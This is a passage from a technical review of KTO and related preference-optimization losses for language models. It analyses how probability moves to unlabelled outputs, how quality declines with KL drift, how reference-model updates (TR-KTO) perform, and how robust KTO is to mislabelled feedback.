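This may help explain why performance on BIG-Bench Hard collapsed when Ethayarajh and colleagues gave KTO a linear value function. Their data came from pairs, and with equal class weights a linear loss depends only on the gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected outputs, however far training moves those rewards. They didn't report what happened to the likelihoods, so the connection is a conjecture.

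### Where KTO leaves the outcome open

The example gives KTO a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down for the same prompt, but real feedback logs rarely contain both for one prompt. If B is the only labelled output and its probability falls from 0.2 to 0.01, the KTO loss at beta 1 is 0.048 whether the lost 0.19 goes to A or to C. Thumbs-up labels on other prompts can help only as far as the model generalises from them, and training on thumbs-down labels alone removes that help.

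Most comparisons of KTO with DPO don't test this situation, because they split existing preference pairs into separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and *Humanline* (2025), a paper on online alignment, all do this. Every thumbs-down in such data has a thumbs-up for the same prompt, which can absorb some of the freed probability. Results from split pairs may therefore understate how much probability goes to unlabelled outputs when the data comes from live use.

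KTO also does not determine how probability is divided among unlabelled outputs. Suppose C stands for a thousand answers, most sensible and a few gibberish. At a fixed reference point, the A-heavy model has the same KTO loss whether its 0.09 for C goes to the sensible answers or to the gibberish. Guo and colleagues describe a loss that, unlike KTO's, includes a penalty covering every possible output. Under that loss, the best model multiplies the probability of every unlabelled output by the same constant, so none of them can gain on the others. Desirable outputs get a larger multiplier and undesirable ones a smaller one.

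KTO with equal class weights also fails to constrain outputs with conflicting labels. If A and B each have one thumbs-up and one thumbs-down, the loss on each output is (1 − s) + s, which is 1 whatever the model does, so the C-heavy model scores as well as the reference model. Under the same conditions, DPO at least keeps the implied rewards of A and B equal, and BCO, whose loss has a finite optimum, would keep both outputs at the reference point. KTO's flat loss doesn't change the probabilities of these outputs, but it also doesn't counteract changes caused by training on other prompts.

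Saturation is the remaining weakness, and it matters only after a desirable output's probability has begun to fall. At the start of training, all implied rewards are zero. If each preference pair is split into two separately labeled examples and the classes have equal weight, KTO pushes the desirable output A up and the undesirable output B down equally hard. DPO does the same, so the two losses initially move the model in the same direction. Any side effect that lowers A's probability under DPO in those first steps should also appear under KTO.

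KTO then begins to correct itself. Suppose beta is 0.1, the reference point is zero, and A has fallen by 10 nats and B by 30. The weight formula from the previous section gives 0.020 for the upward push on A and 0.0045 for the downward push on B. The push on A now has the larger weight because B has saturated first. DPO always weights the two pushes equally.

But the correction works only if it comes early. Once A has fallen by 50 nats, saturation has removed nearly all of the upward push. A desirable output that falls that far can therefore stay down under KTO, even though the loss would be much lower if it recovered.

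### A tree with nine endings

Real language models have too many possible outputs to track where all the probability goes, so Rafailov and colleagues built a toy version in which every output can be tracked. A small recurrent neural network starts at the root of a tree and picks one of three branches, then one of three more. Its third choice always leads to the same final state, so there are nine distinct paths through the tree.

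They first trained the network to imitate three example sequences. They then trained it with DPO, IPO or SLiC, at beta values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, on a single comparison in which one of those sequences was preferred to another. They used so little data to exaggerate the shortage of labels in real training.

At every beta, DPO, IPO and SLiC moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the comparison, often concentrating it on a few of them. Under IPO and SLiC, the probability of the compared sequences sometimes fell sharply. In one DPO run the preferred sequence kept much of its probability, and three repetitions gave different outcomes. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this variation as a sign that the loss has many solutions.

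Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, repeated the experiment with KTO included. They trained the network for 50 epochs on the three examples and 200 epochs on the one comparison, and averaged the results over 100 random starting points. Under DPO and IPO, the probability of unseen sequences rose. Under plain KTO, the preferred sequence became more likely and the probability didn't spread to other sequences. They report no sign of overoptimization for KTO in this setting.

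The result agrees with the three-output calculation and is direct evidence about KTO, but the conditions were favourable because the only prompt has both a desirable and an undesirable output. An experiment closer to live feedback would give one prompt a single thumbs-down and a different prompt a single thumbs-up. Because the tree has only one starting point, there are also no other prompts from which to form the mismatched pairs that KTO normally uses to estimate its reference point. The tree has only nine endings, so a network can hardly produce an answer much stranger than those the tree's designers had in mind. The result doesn't rule out overoptimization in language models, since Gorbatovski and colleagues found that output quality under KTO fell at high KL divergence on a real dialogue task.

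Gorbatovski and colleagues offer a reason why DPO has trouble reversing a decline in probability. As the gap between the preferred and the rejected output widens, the curvature of the DPO loss shrinks towards zero. If both outputs are losing probability by then, the loss does little to reverse the decline. They derived this for DPO and made a similar argument for IPO. For KTO they relied on experiments, because the reference point makes the derivation difficult.

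### When desirable outputs become less likely

In real training, researchers can track the probabilities of labelled outputs and infer that any probability these lose has moved to other outputs. A decline isn't always a fault. The average implied reward of outputs drawn from the reference model can never be positive, because it equals minus the KL divergence from the reference model to the trained one. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on desirable outputs first, so fresh desirable outputs resemble its own. Their average implied reward should then fall as the trained model moves away from the reference model.

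Rafailov and colleagues tested whether this decline does harm under DPO, IPO and SLiC by comparing it with the models' win rates. Win rates rose at first as preferred outputs became less likely, then fell. Some loss of probability seems to accompany useful learning. The underlying identity follows from probability alone, so it also holds for KTO. But it describes an average, and individual outputs can move the other way. In the A-heavy model above, the average change is −1.44 nats even though A gained 1.50.

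Another comparison suggests that losing probability to unseen outputs itself makes answers worse. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogue data, using either DPO or a variant that updates the reference model during training. They chose beta so that both runs ended at the same KL divergence from the original model. The variant left both preferred and rejected outputs more likely than DPO did, and GPT-4 rated its answers higher. The researchers conclude that keeping probability away from unseen outputs matters more than making rejected outputs as unlikely as possible. The runs also differed in other ways, including beta, so this is suggestive evidence about DPO and weaker evidence about KTO.

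D'Oosterlinck and colleagues made a closer measurement, although they don't present it as a test of KTO. One of their losses, APO-zero, is −σ(βr) for the preferred output plus σ(βr) for the rejected one. Apart from a constant, this is the KTO loss on split pairs with the reference point fixed at zero and equal class weights. They trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets and tracked 100 held-out pairs from each. APO-zero consistently gave the highest implied rewards to both preferred and rejected outputs. DPO's rewards changed similarly in the first steps, then dropped towards the lower rewards of a loss designed to make both kinds of output less likely. One would expect this if KTO and DPO start in the same direction and KTO then keeps the probability of desirable outputs up.

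Those runs used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, one twenty-fifth of what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO on models of this size. The APO-zero result is therefore consistent with their warning that both rewards fall under KTO when the rate is too high. Large steps would magnify the effect of each example's update on other outputs, and saturation would then weaken the correction. This explanation fits the formulas, but neither team tested it.

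When Guo and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with KTO on split dialogue pairs, its average output more than doubled in length, from 113.6 to 235.6, and its win rate fell. They had expected KTO to avoid likelihood underdetermination because it doesn't rely on comparisons. Length is indirect evidence of where the probability went, because the model may have moved towards long outputs unlike any in the data, or may have learned from the labels that raters preferred longer answers.

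Moving the freed probability to desirable outputs doesn't always improve the model. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues imagine a model whose answers usually deserve 9 out of 10, trained on preferred answers worth 8. Making those answers more likely lowers the model's average quality. Their experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct was roughly like this, because weaker models had written about 80% of the preferred answers in their UltraFeedback data. After training on that data with a paired variant of KTO, the model averaged 2.9 points below its starting score across 18 checkpoints on one version of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, and 1.2 points above it on a later version. With the loss designed to lower the probability of both preferred and rejected outputs, it averaged 0.6 and 3.5 points above its starting scores on the two versions.

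## Does quality fall as a KTO-trained model drifts?

When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained a dialogue model with KTO, quality fell at high KL divergence, as it does with paired losses. This is fairly direct evidence, but it comes from one small model, one dataset and a single pass through the data. Researchers have studied the decline more thoroughly for paired losses, and their work helps interpret the KTO result.

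### The curve for paired losses

Rafailov and colleagues studied DPO, IPO and SLiC by training open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used seven values of beta for each loss and tested the finished models as well as four intermediate checkpoints from each run.

Win rate rose and then fell under all three losses, but the pattern depended on model size. The smallest model drifted much further than the others at the same settings, and its quality began to fall almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to overoptimization, and under IPO it showed little or none. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the implied rewards of the two outputs, which may be why it also kept KL divergence lower than DPO and SLiC did. KTO has no such target, so IPO's better results are no reason to expect the same from KTO.

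Rafailov and colleagues then fitted the formula that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning, with the win rate in place of the gold score:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The formula peaks where log d = a/b − 1. If R is the gain over the starting model, the shape of the decline after the peak doesn't depend on a or b. The model keeps 92% of its best gain at twice the peak's KL divergence, 61% at four times, and none at about 7.4 times. If the formula holds, a developer who slightly overshoots the peak therefore loses little.

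The fit had about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve when win rate is plotted against d, but they don't favour this particular formula. Predictions far past the peak, such as where the gain disappears, depend on the choice of curve.

Longer answers are only part of the problem. DPO tends to lengthen answers, so Rafailov and colleagues retrained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a length correction in DPO's loss. It still overoptimized, possibly more than the original. They also found that length explained more of the variation in implied reward in smaller models and in models that had drifted less. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to drift, relies more on simple features of the data.

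### KTO on a dialogue task

Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the preferred replies in Anthropic-HH, a dataset of about 161,000 pairs of assistant replies that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used the fine-tuned model as the reference model, then trained with KTO for one epoch at beta values from 0.01 to 0.5.

To measure quality, the researchers gave each trained model 150 test prompts with provocative content. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 10 on coherence, correctness, level of detail, helpfulness and harmlessness. Past a certain KL divergence, the plain KTO models that had drifted further had lower average scores. DPO and IPO models showed the same pattern.

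The decline was modest. All the scores in the KTO plot, including those for modified versions of the method, lie between about 6.3 and 7.0. If scores for individual answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, which is only a guess, an average over 150 answers has a standard error of about 0.16. Small differences between neighbouring settings could therefore be noise, but the overall decline is less likely to be, because DPO and IPO show a similar pattern. The average combines five qualities, so we can't tell from it whether the models became less accurate, less harmless or worse in some other way.

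The KL values in this plot reach only about 0.5, which seems very low because the log-probability of preferred texts moved by tens of nats in a DPO run from the same study. Gorbatovski and colleagues don't say how they calculated KL divergence, but they probably averaged it over word pieces instead of summing it over whole answers. A value of 0.4 would then mean about 40 nats for an answer of 100 pieces. The plot therefore doesn't establish 0.5 as a safe limit for KL divergence measured over whole answers.

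Each point in the plot is a separate run at a different beta, measured at the end of training. Rafailov and colleagues found that quality fell across intermediate checkpoints within single DPO, IPO and SLiC runs, but the KTO experiment has no such checkpoints. Beta affects how far the model drifts, but it also determines how much weight KTO gives to examples far from the reference point, and that change in weighting could cause some of the decline at low beta.

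The other training conditions were fairly mild. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶, the most that Hugging Face recommends for KTO at a beta of 0.1, and training lasted only one epoch. The data came from pairs, so every prompt with a thumbs-down response also had a thumbs-up one. Quality still fell, which suggests that KTO's apparent immunity in the nine-path toy tree doesn't carry over to real text.

Gorbatovski and colleagues didn't fit a scaling law to the KTO results. A fitted curve would help developers estimate how much drift to allow, but half a dozen runs at one model size are too few to fit it well. Rafailov and colleagues' results also suggest that the constants would change with model size. Using the DPO constants for KTO would be risky because equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal optimization.

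Drift also reduced variety. The researchers used Self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's answers share word sequences, and found that lower beta values made answers more similar under DPO, IPO and KTO. Some of this loss may be harmless, since a model that has learned to avoid bad answers has fewer kinds of answer left to give. But a model could become repetitive across users while its average quality score rises, and a developer who reads answers one at a time could easily miss the repetition.

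### Replacing the reference model during training

Gorbatovski and colleagues proposed reducing overoptimization by updating the reference model during training. They call the KTO version TR-KTO, after "trust region" optimization methods, which search within a limited range around the current solution. A hard update replaces the reference with a copy of the current model every τ steps. A soft update blends the two models' parameters after every step, weighting the current model by α and the old reference by 1 − α.

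Both kinds of update let the model drift further from the original. Just after a hard update, the model and its reference are identical, so every implied reward and the reference point return to zero. For example, at beta 0.1, a desirable output that has risen 30 nats above a reference point of zero has a training weight of only 0.0045. The update restores that weight to its maximum of 0.025, so training pushes the output up more than five times as strongly as it did just before the update. A saturated undesirable output regains its weight in the same way.

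With soft updates, if the model moves at a steady pace, the reference trails it by (1 − α)/α steps, which is nine steps at α = 0.1 and less than one step at α = 0.6. The implied reward then compares the model with a very recent version of itself, so examples hardly saturate. This makes the loss behave much like the linear version of KTO that collapsed on BIG-Bench Hard. But when Gorbatovski and colleagues applied TR-KTO with α = 0.8 to a Llama model, it didn't collapse on questions from that benchmark, which suggests that removing saturation isn't enough by itself to cause collapse.

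On the dialogue task, TR-KTO overoptimized later than plain KTO, despite restraining the model so little. The two methods scored about the same at low KL divergence, but TR-KTO scored better at higher values, and its best average score was higher than plain KTO reached at any beta. Two models equally far from the original can therefore differ in quality because they moved in different directions.

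Direct comparisons gave smaller and less consistent gains. GPT-4 judged 500 pairs of answers for each setting, with beta at 0.05. At that sample size, a gap of less than about 7 or 8 percentage points between wins and losses could easily be due to chance. With hard updates every 512 steps, the 2.8-billion-parameter TR-KTO model won 40.4% of the dialogue comparisons with plain KTO and lost 33.6%. The 6.9-billion-parameter version won 35.8% and lost 37.8%. The benefit was clearer on Reddit summaries, where the 6.9-billion-parameter version won 50.8% and lost 35.8%.

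Other update settings produced results that are hard to explain. At seven of the thirteen settings tried on the dialogue task, plain KTO won between 75% and 88% of the comparisons. TR-KTO lost heavily at α = 0.3 but was about even at α = 0.4. With updates every 1,024 steps, TR-KTO should match plain KTO until step 1,024 of roughly 1,250, when the learning rate is already low. Yet it won 11.8% of those comparisons and lost 79.0%. On the five quality scores, the two methods were close to even at these settings. Some of the runs or comparisons may have differed in a way that the researchers didn't report.

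### Less overoptimization, or better training?

Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. In the "base" setting, they fine-tuned the raw model on conversations and then trained it on UltraFeedback preferences. In the "instruct" setting, they started from Meta's instruction-tuned model, generated eight answers to each prompt with it, and used a ranking model to pick the best and worst. The table gives percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for the AI judge's bias toward longer answers. Hard updates came every 32 steps, and soft updates used α = 0.8.

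| Setting and loss | Fixed reference | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 |
| Base, DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| Base, IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 |
| Instruct, KTO | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |
| Instruct, DPO | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Instruct, IPO | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |

The models scored 8.5 (base) and 24.9 (instruct) before preference training, so all the methods improved on their starting points. In the base setting, hard updates added 9.5 points to DPO but only 2.3 to KTO. In the instruct setting, they added 2.5 points to DPO and 8.2 to KTO. These gains in final win rate don't establish how much overoptimization the updates removed. The researchers measured KL divergence only for the small Pythia model, and the Llama results don't include checkpoints that would show whether plain KTO had passed its peak.

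The gains could come from reducing overoptimization or equally from curing underfitting. KTO gives little weight to examples once they saturate, including hard ones that the model still gets wrong. A hard update restores their weight, which would help a model that had learned too little. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would need to give plain KTO the same chance to improve by trying several learning rates and training lengths as well as several values of beta. Gorbatovski and colleagues varied beta on the dialogue task but kept the learning rate and number of epochs fixed.

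The fixed-reference scores are a further difficulty, because they come from an earlier paper by Meng, Xia and Chen, whose setup Gorbatovski and colleagues reproduced. The effect of this choice shows up when the updates become rarer, in the base setting:

| Steps between hard updates | KTO | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11.8 | 26.4 | 25.1 |
| 32 | 16.5 | 27.7 | 28.1 |
| 64 | 20.3 | 24.3 | 25.4 |
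| 128 | 20.2 | 21.7 | 21.6 |
| 256 | 20.7 | 20.3 | 19.3 |
| No updates (earlier paper) | 14.2 | 18.2 | 14.4 |

The run lasts about 480 steps, so an interval of 256 allows only one update, roughly halfway through. As updates become rarer, the method gets closer to the plain loss, and the DPO and IPO scores fall towards their fixed-reference values, as expected. The KTO score stays near 20, so it would have to drop by more than 6 points when the last update is removed. The same discrepancy appears with very weak soft updates (α = 0.1), where DPO and IPO score within a point or so of their fixed-reference values but KTO scores 18.0.

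Plain KTO would probably have scored well above 14.2 if Gorbatovski and colleagues had trained it themselves. In that case, most of the apparent gain from a well-chosen update interval comes from the low baseline they borrowed. They also chose the better intervals using scores on the same benchmark, which tends to inflate the selected scores. The table does suggest that frequent updates hurt KTO more than DPO and IPO, since KTO's score falls below even the borrowed baseline with updates every 16 steps.

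A higher chat score also didn't mean better results on every benchmark. In the instruct setting, TR-KTO with hard updates scored 8.0 points higher than plain KTO on GSM8K but 10.7 points lower on MATH, a set of competition problems. Its average across MixEval, a mixture of existing benchmarks, was 75.5, compared with 76.1 for plain KTO.

The researchers' explanation of why updates help also has a weakness. They argue that a flattened loss can't reverse a decline in the probability of good outputs. If so, a lower beta should help, because it keeps the loss from flattening, but the overoptimized models in their experiments were the ones with low beta. For DPO at beta 0.05, they also plotted the factor that should shrink towards zero as the loss flattens. It started at 0.5, and its average stayed above about 0.43 for the whole run. The loss may have flattened much more for individual pairs,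 but there was little flattening overall for an update to undo.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that updating the reference model on a fixed schedule can add KL divergence without improving the trained model. They instead adjust beta separately for each preference pair, and report a better trade-off between quality and KL divergence than TR-DPO on Anthropic-HH. They didn't apply this method to KTO, and its test for changing beta compares two outputs to the same prompt, which unpaired feedback doesn't provide.

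On the dialogue task, updating the reference model seems to let a KTO-trained model drift further before quality falls. The Llama results show that updating the reference can raise scores, though the size of the gain is uncertain. They don't show that the gain comes from less overoptimization.

### What the worse outputs look like

An average score doesn't show how a model fails. With DPO, the most visible failure is rambling. When Ethayarajh and colleagues skipped the usual first step of supervised fine-tuning, DPO models wrote much longer responses and invented entire conversations, including the user's turns. KTO models kept roughly the same average response length. For Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters, KTO by itself was competitive with supervised fine-tuning followed by KTO, which wasn't true of any other method they tested.

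In one of their samples, a user asked a 30-billion-parameter model for shows similar to *Breaking Bad*. The KTO version named three and stopped, while the DPO version gave a vague answer, then made up further questions from the user and answered those too. The DPO model had been through supervised fine-tuning first, so that training doesn't always prevent this.

KTO's stable output length is consistent with its tendency to keep desirable outputs likely. A desirable answer includes the marker that ends it, so a model that assigns less probability to such answers may also become less likely to stop. This is a conjecture, since Ethayarajh and colleagues didn't track the marker's probability. But in Guo and colleagues' dialogue experiment, average output length more than doubled under KTO while the win rate fell. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained on a mixture of three datasets, and the difference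 may come from what their raters rewarded or from the training settings.

Gorbatovski and colleagues saw repetition when they updated the reference model aggressively. One DPO model with soft updates and a beta of 0.01 repeated words, which made its answers unusually long. Training and text generation also became unstable with α at 0.9 or with hard updates more often than every 16 steps, and they left those runs out of their results. They don't report such repetition for plain KTO.

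Worse answers can also be fluent. Gorbatovski and colleagues' KTO model, when asked whether staff take a donor's blood pressure before a blood donation, said they don't, then gave sensible-sounding advice. The DPO and IPO models made the same mistake. The example shows why a check for gibberish or excessive length would miss some bad answers, but it doesn't demonstrate overoptimization, because these models used beta values that the researchers considered good choices.

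The models showed no broad capability loss after one epoch. On MixEval, KTO raised the Llama base model's average from 64.8 to 71.4 and the instruct model's from 74.7 to 76.1. Some individual scores fell. The instruct model dropped from 86.5 to 80.7 on GSM8K and from 44.9 to 41.6 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. DPO caused similar losses, with scores of 80.0 and 39.5. The largest apparent drops were on GPQA's science questions and WinoGrande's language puzzles, but these aren't informative because all the scores on both tests are multiples of 25, which suggests that each test had only about four questions.

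Stronger training may have reduced quality more. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the same Llama instruct model on UltraFeedback with KTO at their recommended learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and report a length-corrected AlpacaEval score of 18.9. Gorbatovski and colleagues report 24.9 for the model before this training. The two teams may have run the benchmark differently, so the gap is only a hint that KTO made the model worse. The data could also be responsible, rather than the drift, because UltraFeedback's answers come from other models, some of them weaker. The KTO model that scored 33.1 in Gorbatovski and colleagues' table was trained on its own answers.

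Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, adapted KTO to Stable Diffusion, a model that turns text into images by removing noise step by step. They trained it on about 238,000 desirable and 691,000 undesirable images, counting an image as desirable if at least one person had preferred it to another. They claim that their method avoids reward hacking because it learns directly from preferences instead of from a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that argument, because paired losses also use no separate reward model and still overoptimize.

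The image results don't show whether quality would fall with more training, because they come from a finished model. Li and colleagues used several automatic judges to compare the trained model's pictures with the original's. The trained model won 86.0% of comparisons on attractiveness and 85.2% on PickScore, a judge from the same research as the training data. It won only 62.0% on CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches its description, and 62.0% on HPS v2, another model that predicts human preferences. People also preferred the trained model's pictures to the original's. If the CLIP score fell with further training while PickScore kept rising, that would be a clear sign of overoptimization.

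The largest gap in these experiments is that they don't show the effect of long training. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend more epochs when KTO underfits, but they ran their main comparisons of KTO settings for one epoch and don't report how quality changes over several. Gorbatovski and colleagues also stopped after one. A developer who trains for longer is therefore going beyond what either team measured, and needs to have an outside judge compare saved checkpoints to find out whether the later ones are still improving.

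## Is KTO robust to wrong labels?

KTO has a good theoretical defence against random label errors. A right and a wrong label on the same output push the model equally hard in opposite directions, so if most labels are right, the errors cancel on average. Ethayarajh and colleagues stress a different defence, that KTO ignores mislabelled examples, which is weaker than it sounds. Neither defence helps when raters make the same mistake about the same kind of output. No published experiment appears to have flipped thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels and then trained a model on them with KTO, so the evidence comes from theory and from work on paired losses.

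### Ignoring labels that contradict the model

Proposition 4.1 of the KTO paper states that an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks to zero as its implied reward moves infinitely far from the reference point in either direction, provided that the gradient of the output's log-probability stays bounded. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that this saturation can keep KTO from fitting wrong labels. For example, a thumbs-up on an output with a very negative implied reward may be a mistake, and KTO neglects the example.

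At the start of training, however, every implied reward is zero, so a wrong label has the same weight as a right one. It loses weight only after other examples have moved the output's implied reward a long way. Suppose a user accidentally clicks thumbs-up on "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. At a beta of 0.1, that label loses half its weight only once the other labels have made "Sydney" about 45 million times less likely than under the reference model, and by then the mistake is harmless anyway. The implied reward of a long answer can move that far more easily.

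The weight also depends only on the output's distance from the reference point, not on its label. For example, if a bad answer's implied reward is 20 nats below the reference point and beta is 0.1, a correct thumbs-down and a mistaken thumbs-up both have a weight of 0.0105. If 20% of the labels on such answers are wrong, the wrong labels keep 20% of the total weight throughout training, because saturation reduces the weight of right and wrong labels equally.

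That is still better than DPO, which gives wrong labels a growing share of the weight. Suppose raters got 20% of comparisons backwards and beta is 0.1. When the gap between the better and the worse answer reaches 14 nats, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.02 and a flipped pair has a weight of 0.08. Correct pairs are four times as common, so the two groups cancel out and the gap stops growing. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* that DPO puts the most weight on badly misranked pairs, which are often the mislabelled ones. When they simulated repeated noisy comparisons of a single pair, the learned preference for the better answer settled near one minus the flip rate, as the calculation above implies.

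A thumbs-up output may also have a very negative implied reward because it is good in an unusual way. The correct answer to a probability puzzle, for instance, may look like the wrong answers that raters usually reject. KTO would neglect that label as it would a misclick. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) gives a theoretical reason to worry about this. When errors are uncommon and fall mainly on hard examples, the label on a rare example is still more likely to be right than wrong, so it is best to fit it.

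Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest lowering beta when KTO neglects hard examples, but this also restores the weight of wrongly labeled examples. A developer who lowers beta therefore can't count on saturation to filter out labeling errors.

Statisticians call an estimation method "redescending" if an observation's influence falls to zero as the observation becomes more extreme. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, proved that DPO, IPO and three variants of DPO designed for noisy labels lack this property. Under DPO, the influence of a flipped pair levels off above zero. They didn't analyse KTO, but KTO's weight does fall to zero. Their own loss, Hölder-DPO, multiplies DPO's weight by a power of the predicted probability that the label is right. When the exponent is one, the resulting weight has the same bell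 shape as KTO's, but it applies to pairs instead of single outputs.

This resemblance counts in KTO's favour, but their proof doesn't directly extend to KTO. They measure how a small share of flipped labels moves the best model for clean data. They assume that this model is a well-defined minimum, but KTO's loss has no minimum at a finite implied reward. Their result also describes a model that has already learned from clean labels, whereas a KTO model must learn while the wrong labels still have full weight.

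### When raters contradict one another

Theorem 4.3 covers a prompt with two possible outputs, A and B, over which raters disagree. A majority share p of the comparisons favours A. In the best DPO model, the odds of A against B equal the reference model's odds multiplied by $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$. If the reference model favours B by more than that factor, the best DPO model still produces B more often. A KTO update with equal class weights always raises the odds of A.

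The size of the factor shows how strongly the reference model must favour B for DPO to fail in this way:

| Share of comparisons favouring A | Factor at beta 0.1 | Factor at beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 55% | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 58 | 2.3 |
| 70% | about 4,800 | 5.4 |

With a 60% majority and the default beta, the reference model must give the minority's output more than about 58 times the probability of the majority's. For short answers, only a badly mistaken reference model would do this. The condition is easier to meet for long answers, because a factor of 58 is about 4 nats and the log-probabilities of two 200-word texts can easily differ by more than that. But the model will rarely produce either text word for word, so which of the two is more likely has little effect on what users see.

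The theorem also compares the end result of DPO training with a single step of KTO. Suppose the reference model favours B by 100 to 1 and 60% of comparisons favour A. The best DPO model raises A's probability from 1% to 37%, which still leaves B ahead. One small KTO step leaves A at barely more than 1%. DPO's first step also favours A and, by the formulas in the proof, is twice as large as KTO's at the same beta.

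DPO and KTO should be compared at the same stage of training. Early on, both move the model towards the majority's output. With unlimited training, DPO stops at 37% in this example, while KTO continues until A has nearly all the probability. KTO therefore ends up following the majority more closely, but it would go just as far if the majority were only 51%.

Ethayarajh and colleagues revised the proofs in the current version of their paper. The proof of this theorem assumes that A and B are the only possible outputs and that the reference point stays fixed during the update, so it doesn't cover probability that moves to unlabelled outputs. The proof also requires conflicting labels on both outputs to the same prompt, which are rare in a log of individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels.

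Following the majority corrects errors only if the majority is right. If 60% of raters overlook the same mistake in an answer, KTO's update favours that answer. Raters may also disagree because they want different things, and then the minority hasn't made an error. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness and could make people's preferences more uniform if developers used KTO widely.

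### Why random errors cancel

KTO's strongest claim to robustness rests on the symmetry of its loss. With class weights of 1, the loss is 1 − s for a thumbs-up and s for a thumbs-down, where s is the logistic function of beta times the distance from the reference point. The two always add up to 1. Suppose each label has the same probability e of being flipped, whatever the output. The expected loss on an output that deserves a thumbs-up is then

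$$(1-e)(1-s) + e\,s \;=\; (1-2e)(1-s) + e$$

The last term is a constant, so its gradient is zero. The expected gradient is therefore the clean-label gradient multiplied by 1 − 2e, and the same holds for an output that deserves a thumbs-down. With 20% of labels flipped, the expected gradient points in the same direction as with clean labels but is 60% as large. With 40% flipped, it is 20% as large.

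The result requires equal class weights, because otherwise the two losses don't add up to a constant. It also treats the reference point as fixed within a training step, as KTO does in practice. The usual batch estimate of the reference point doesn't depend on which outputs have a thumbs-up, so a flipped label doesn't distort it directly.

*Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) proves that a loss is robust in this sense exactly when its values for the two labels add up to a constant. *RoLNiP* (2023), a paper on learning from noisy comparisons, lists the sigmoid loss, which has the same form as KTO's, as meeting this condition and the logarithmic loss of DPO and BCO as failing it. Among convex losses, only linear ones meet it.

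By this argument, KTO with a linear value function is as robust to random label flips as standard KTO. Its examples never saturate, so the protection comes from the symmetry of the loss and doesn't need saturation. However, the linear version collapsed on BIG-Bench Hard, so a loss can be robust to random errors and still train a bad model.

Because of this symmetry, the developer also doesn't need to estimate the flip rate e, the fraction of labels that are wrong. Robust DPO (rDPO) corrects for random flips by subtracting a share of the loss that DPO would have if the labels were reversed. Its formula uses e, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, so the developer has to know or guess it. Applying the same correction to KTO with equal class weights changes the loss only by a constant and a scaling factor, so the developer can leave the correction out and perhaps raise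 the learning rate instead.

All this concerns the average gradient, but a training run has a limited number of labels. Flips weaken the signal without reducing the random variation between examples. By a rough calculation, if a fraction e of labels is flipped, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to average out that variation equally well. That is 2.8 times as many with 20% flipped and 25 times with 40%. Extra epochs don't make up for missing labels, because the model sees the same wrong labels on each pass and may memorise them. Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, studied clinical prediction and found that standard methods for noisy labels can do well on average but still make arbitrary mistakes about individual people. A KTO-trained model could likewise improve overall while learning wrong answers to particular questions.

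One drawback of this robustness is that symmetric losses don't recover the true probability of each label, even with unlimited data, as *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) shows. In KTO, the same symmetry that lets random errors cancel also means that no finite reward minimizes the loss, so the implied reward never settles at a level that reflects how many raters approve of an output.

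Random errors may also be more common for good answers than for bad ones, or the reverse. If users mark 5% of good answers down and 40% of bad answers up, KTO's average push on good answers keeps 90% of its strength, while its average push on bad answers keeps only 20%. Both pushes are still in the right direction, but the result is much like training with unequal class weights.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem for paired comparisons by treating two different error rates as a single average rate. This works because swapping the two answers in a comparison also swaps its label. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down label rates only one answer, so there is nothing to swap, and KTO can't use this argument on unpaired feedback.

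### Errors that favour one kind of output

If 100 of 1,000 answers are labelled wrongly at random, every kind of answer keeps 80% of its push in the right direction. But if all 100 errors are thumbs-up on confident but false answers, and the data contains 150 such answers, two thirds of them have a thumbs-up. The error rate e for this group is then 2/3 and 1 − 2e is −1/3, so KTO makes confident falsehoods more likely, although the overall error rate is still 10%.

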